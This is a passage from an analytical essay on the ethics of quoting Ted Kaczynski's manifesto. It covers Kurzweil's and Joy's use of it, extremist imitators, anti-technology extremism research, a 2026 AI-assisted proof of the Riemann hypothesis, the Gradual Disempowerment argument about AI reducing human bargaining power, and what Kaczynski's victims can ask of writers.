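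The arrest changed some minds. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Ethics of Journalism and Unabomber Case*, Ed Fouhy of the Pew Center for Civic Journalism said that publication had turned out to be a good decision, though he and others still feared the precedent. He seems right about the result, since Kaczynski had another bomb ready and publication may well have saved a life. This is the strongest evidence against Gelernter's view that the papers should have refused to publish.

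The same defence isn't available to anyone who quoted the manifesto later. By 1999 Kaczynski was in prison for life, so quoting him could no longer help catch him. It couldn't give him many new readers either, since the text was already easy to find. But Kurzweil and Joy could give him standing. His publisher understood this and printed Joy's concession, in an altered form, at the front of *Technological Slavery*.

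Moen has the best answer to the argument about rewards, which is that it is too late for silence. The historian Edward Tenner makes a similar point in *Bloody-Minded Philosophers*, where he writes that most early readers were condescending or scornful, but that it was easier to imprison Kaczynski than to ignore his work. If people are going to read the manifesto anyway, they are better off with a careful criticism than without one. Even a hostile analysis may flatter the killer, as Gelernter might say, but it also makes him a less attractive model, and it is hard to see how reading that his argument fails would encourage later attackers.

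Moen's answer is a better defense of criticizing Kaczynski's text than of borrowing from it. Kurzweil didn't need to quote 600 words of Kaczynski to discuss dependence on machines. He could have paraphrased the argument and credited Kaczynski in a note, and his readers would have lost very little. Joy had more reason to quote the passage, because it was already in Kurzweil's book and he wanted to answer it. But instead of really answering it, he says it has some merit and moves on to Moravec.

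### Influence and guesswork

If the argument about rewards is right, we should expect imitators, and Kaczynski has had some. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied parts of the manifesto, mostly from the pages about leftists, almost word for word into his own. The Mexican group that sent bombs to scientists took its ideas from Kaczynski, and the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo quoted him. The attackers' writings show his influence, but they don't show that any of them would have refrained from violence without it.

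Luigi Mangione's case is less clear. Prosecutors charged him with shooting Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York on 4 December 2024. He pleaded not guilty later that month, but the political theorist Paul Sagar treats him as the killer. According to Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, Mangione posted a review of Kaczynski's ideas on the book site Goodreads in January 2024. Mangione called Kaczynski violent and rightly imprisoned, but also an extreme political revolutionary, and praised his predictions. Sagar also cites private journal entries in which Mangione favoured targeted assassinations and complained that Kaczynski's indiscriminate killing would only put ordinary people off.

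Together these show that Mangione had read Kaczynski, admired some of his ideas and thought about his methods, but not that Kaczynski made anyone shoot an insurance executive. The stated grievance was against health insurers, and the journal entries criticise Kaczynski's tactics. Sagar himself says that the extent of any direct influence will probably never be known.

Most of Kaczynski's admirers don't do anything violent. Ahmari (2023), in *The rise of the Unabomber right*, found mainly memes, weightlifting and diets on the American online right, and didn't think readers needed to worry yet. He also wrote that Kaczynski had used terrorism to disrupt "the power process", when Kaczynski accused industrial society of disrupting it. Evidently people can know Kaczynski's name and vocabulary without knowing his argument. Tinline (2026), in *The Unabomber was a monster*, wrote in September that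 a new Netflix film was arriving as Kaczynski's war on technology gained admirers on both the left and the right.

Researchers on extremism were more worried by then. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams calls Kaczynski the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism. She distinguishes movements that want to destroy industry or a particular technology, such as artificial intelligence, from extremists who combine hostility to technology with another cause. She argues that social media posts could draw people from ordinary anger about technology towards violence, and cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults.

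This association is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't establish what causes what. Fear of technology might make people more willing to support violence, or distrust of governments and companies might produce both. Expressing support for violence in a survey is also very different from building a bomb, which very few people do.

Nobody seems to have shown that any attacker came to Kaczynski through Kurzweil or Joy. Both men quoted three paragraphs that recommend no violence, and the complete manifesto was free online. If technologists have contributed to the problem, the way they talk about artificial intelligence is at least as plausible a cause as their quoting Kaczynski. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing the technology as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. That would implicate Kurzweil's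 forecasts more than his quotation, but this hypothesis is just as unproven in his case.

Kaczynski's writing drew attention in a harmless way in November 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. Sagar writes that within days, one of Kaczynski's letters had spread widely online because it predicted that AI would end human-centred mathematics.

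The prediction about theorems looks good, though Alpöge's part in the work suggests that mathematicians aren't obsolete yet. The prediction also wasn't unusual. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote in 2000 that he expected computers to be better than people at proving theorems by 2099. People probably shared the letter because a famous killer wrote it, which is the effect Gelernter complained about. And a correct forecast about theorems doesn't support a revolution against industry.

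### A few premises away

In Kurzweil's book, Molly objects that Kurzweil is discrediting the Luddites by making Kaczynski their spokesman. Gelernter's history strengthens her objection, because he was a peaceful critic of technology. Kaczynski mistook him for a promoter of it and nearly killed him, and writers looking for a critic of technology then quoted Kaczynski. In *Time*, Gelernter says that *Mirror Worlds* contains a debate between his pro-technology and anti-technology sides, which the sceptical side won. He had also attacked the use of computers in schools, and some colleagues regarded his writing as traitorous.

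Sagar's essay shows how the association can damage other people. Sagar warns that people who find their own outlook "only a few premises away" from Kaczynski's must have made a serious mistake somewhere. This doesn't work as a test of whether a worldview is true, because two people can share most of their premises and still reach very different conclusions over one. Joy accepts some of the reasoning about dependence on machines, but he doesn't want to destroy industry because he thinks treaties could control dangerous technologies. Abrams reports that anti-technology extremists generally see technology as a machine whose parts all depend on one another. Kurzweil accepted much the same claim, yet he founded technology companies.

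Sagar's warning makes more sense as one about people whose restraint depends on a guess. Imagine somebody who believes the following:

1. A technology will probably kill everyone.
2. Preventing this matters more than anything else.
3. Killing the people who build it wouldn't help.

Only the third belief keeps this person from murder, and because it is a belief about tactics, a change in circumstances could overturn it. Skrbina was in roughly this position when he told Hsu that it was an open question whether the bombings were justified. A second person might share the first belief, agreeing with Kaczynski about the danger, but also hold that murder is wrong even when it might work. If something is wrong with the first person's worldview, it is the lack of that moral limit, and becoming more optimistic about technology is not the only way to fix it.

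The best reply to Molly is that critics of technology aren't responsible for Kaczynski, and that their opponents will mention him whether or not anyone quotes him. Critics therefore have a good reason to discuss him, since one who has already explained where he goes wrong is in a better position than one who has avoided the subject. This does little to justify Kurzweil's use of him, because Kurzweil opposed the Luddites and was choosing their representative for them. Abrams is fairer in this respect, since she says that many grievances about technology are legitimate before she turns to the people who exploit them.

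### Getting the ideas elsewhere

It is hard to see why a writer should use Kaczynski if the same ideas are available from someone who hasn't killed anybody. A writer could cite Ellul for the claim that technology forms a unified system, and Moravec for the idea of machines displacing people. Joy found Moravec's book around the time he started showing his friends the quoted Kaczynski passage.

A reader today has a better source for the drift into dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden seizure of power by machines. The argument goes roughly like this:

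1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them, as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another, and competition pushes companies and states to use it.
3. As they need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. People also lose the wages, votes and bargaining power they would have used to object.

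In the quoted passage, Kaczynski says that people would be at the mercy of the machines, but he doesn't say why the machines' decisions would stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason that doesn't require ill will from a machine or a ruthless elite. Their argument also doesn't depend on the power process, so a reader who doesn't object to a comfortable life without work can still find it alarming. Kaczynski made a similar point about usefulness in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, but went much further, claiming that competition would eliminate almost everyone.

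The best defense of citing Kaczynski is that honest writers credit the sources they use. Joy encountered the argument in Kaczynski's words. If he had cited only Moravec, he would have hidden where he got it, and Moravec makes a different argument, about competition for resources. This defense justifies naming Kaczynski but doesn't require reprinting him. It also doesn't justify Kelly's decision to feature Kaczynski most prominently, since Kelly knew Langdon Winner's work on autonomous technology.

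Fleming and Moen both had to engage with the manifesto itself. A historian can't explain Kaczynski's ideology by reading Ellul alone, and a philosopher who wants to persuade readers to reject the manifesto has to address its arguments.

### What the victims can ask

Gelernter would probably dislike being told he has a claim as a victim. He told Lamb that no man in his right mind wants to think of himself as one, and that getting blown up wasn't one of the big stories in his life. He was angry at reporters who offered to make sure victims got a fair hearing. His argument about Harvard concerns what a community owes itself, although it draws much of its force from the injuries.

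Still, the people Kaczynski hurt have an interest in what others do with his writing. He attacked them to draw attention to it, so each new use of the text benefits in some way from those attacks, and the people he killed can't object. Gelernter writes that Thomas Mosser's youngest child was 15 months old when the bomb killed her father, and would not remember him.

The best reply is that victims' interest in how the manifesto is discussed doesn't entitle them to forbid discussion. Victims may disagree with one another, and a rule that let any of them forbid discussion would also stop the critics who want to make the manifesto less persuasive. But a writer can do several things for them with little effort. He can say what the bombs did before asking readers to admire the reasoning, name the people who died, and not follow Skrbina's introduction in describing the crimes as a form of self-defence.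 Joy did the first of these, but he named only Gelernter, who survived, and none of the three men who died. He also doesn't say whether he asked Gelernter about reprinting the passage, though Gelernter had by then attacked this kind of attention in a magazine and a book.

The courts had to settle the more practical question of whether the government could edit and auction Kaczynski's papers, which ran to more than 40,000 pages. The government wanted to remove all references to the people he had hurt and use the proceeds to pay restitution to four of his victims. Kaczynski objected that this violated his freedom of speech. Lawyers who spoke to the Yale Daily News in 2007 thought he had a point about the editing, but that the government could take the physical papers as long as he kept copies, because he would still have his ideas.

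Gelernter wrote to the court in 2005 that a sale might become a "P.R. bonanza" for Kaczynski. Two years later he still called the auction revolting, but he said he would love to see some of the victims get restitution, since they deserved whatever they could get. In 2011 the US Marshals Service sold Kaczynski's belongings in an online auction, including his typewriters and a handwritten copy of the manifesto, and raised about $232,000 for the victims. Buyers paid most of that money because of the fame Gelernter had objected to, since hardly anyone would otherwise have paid thousands of dollars for an old typewriter.
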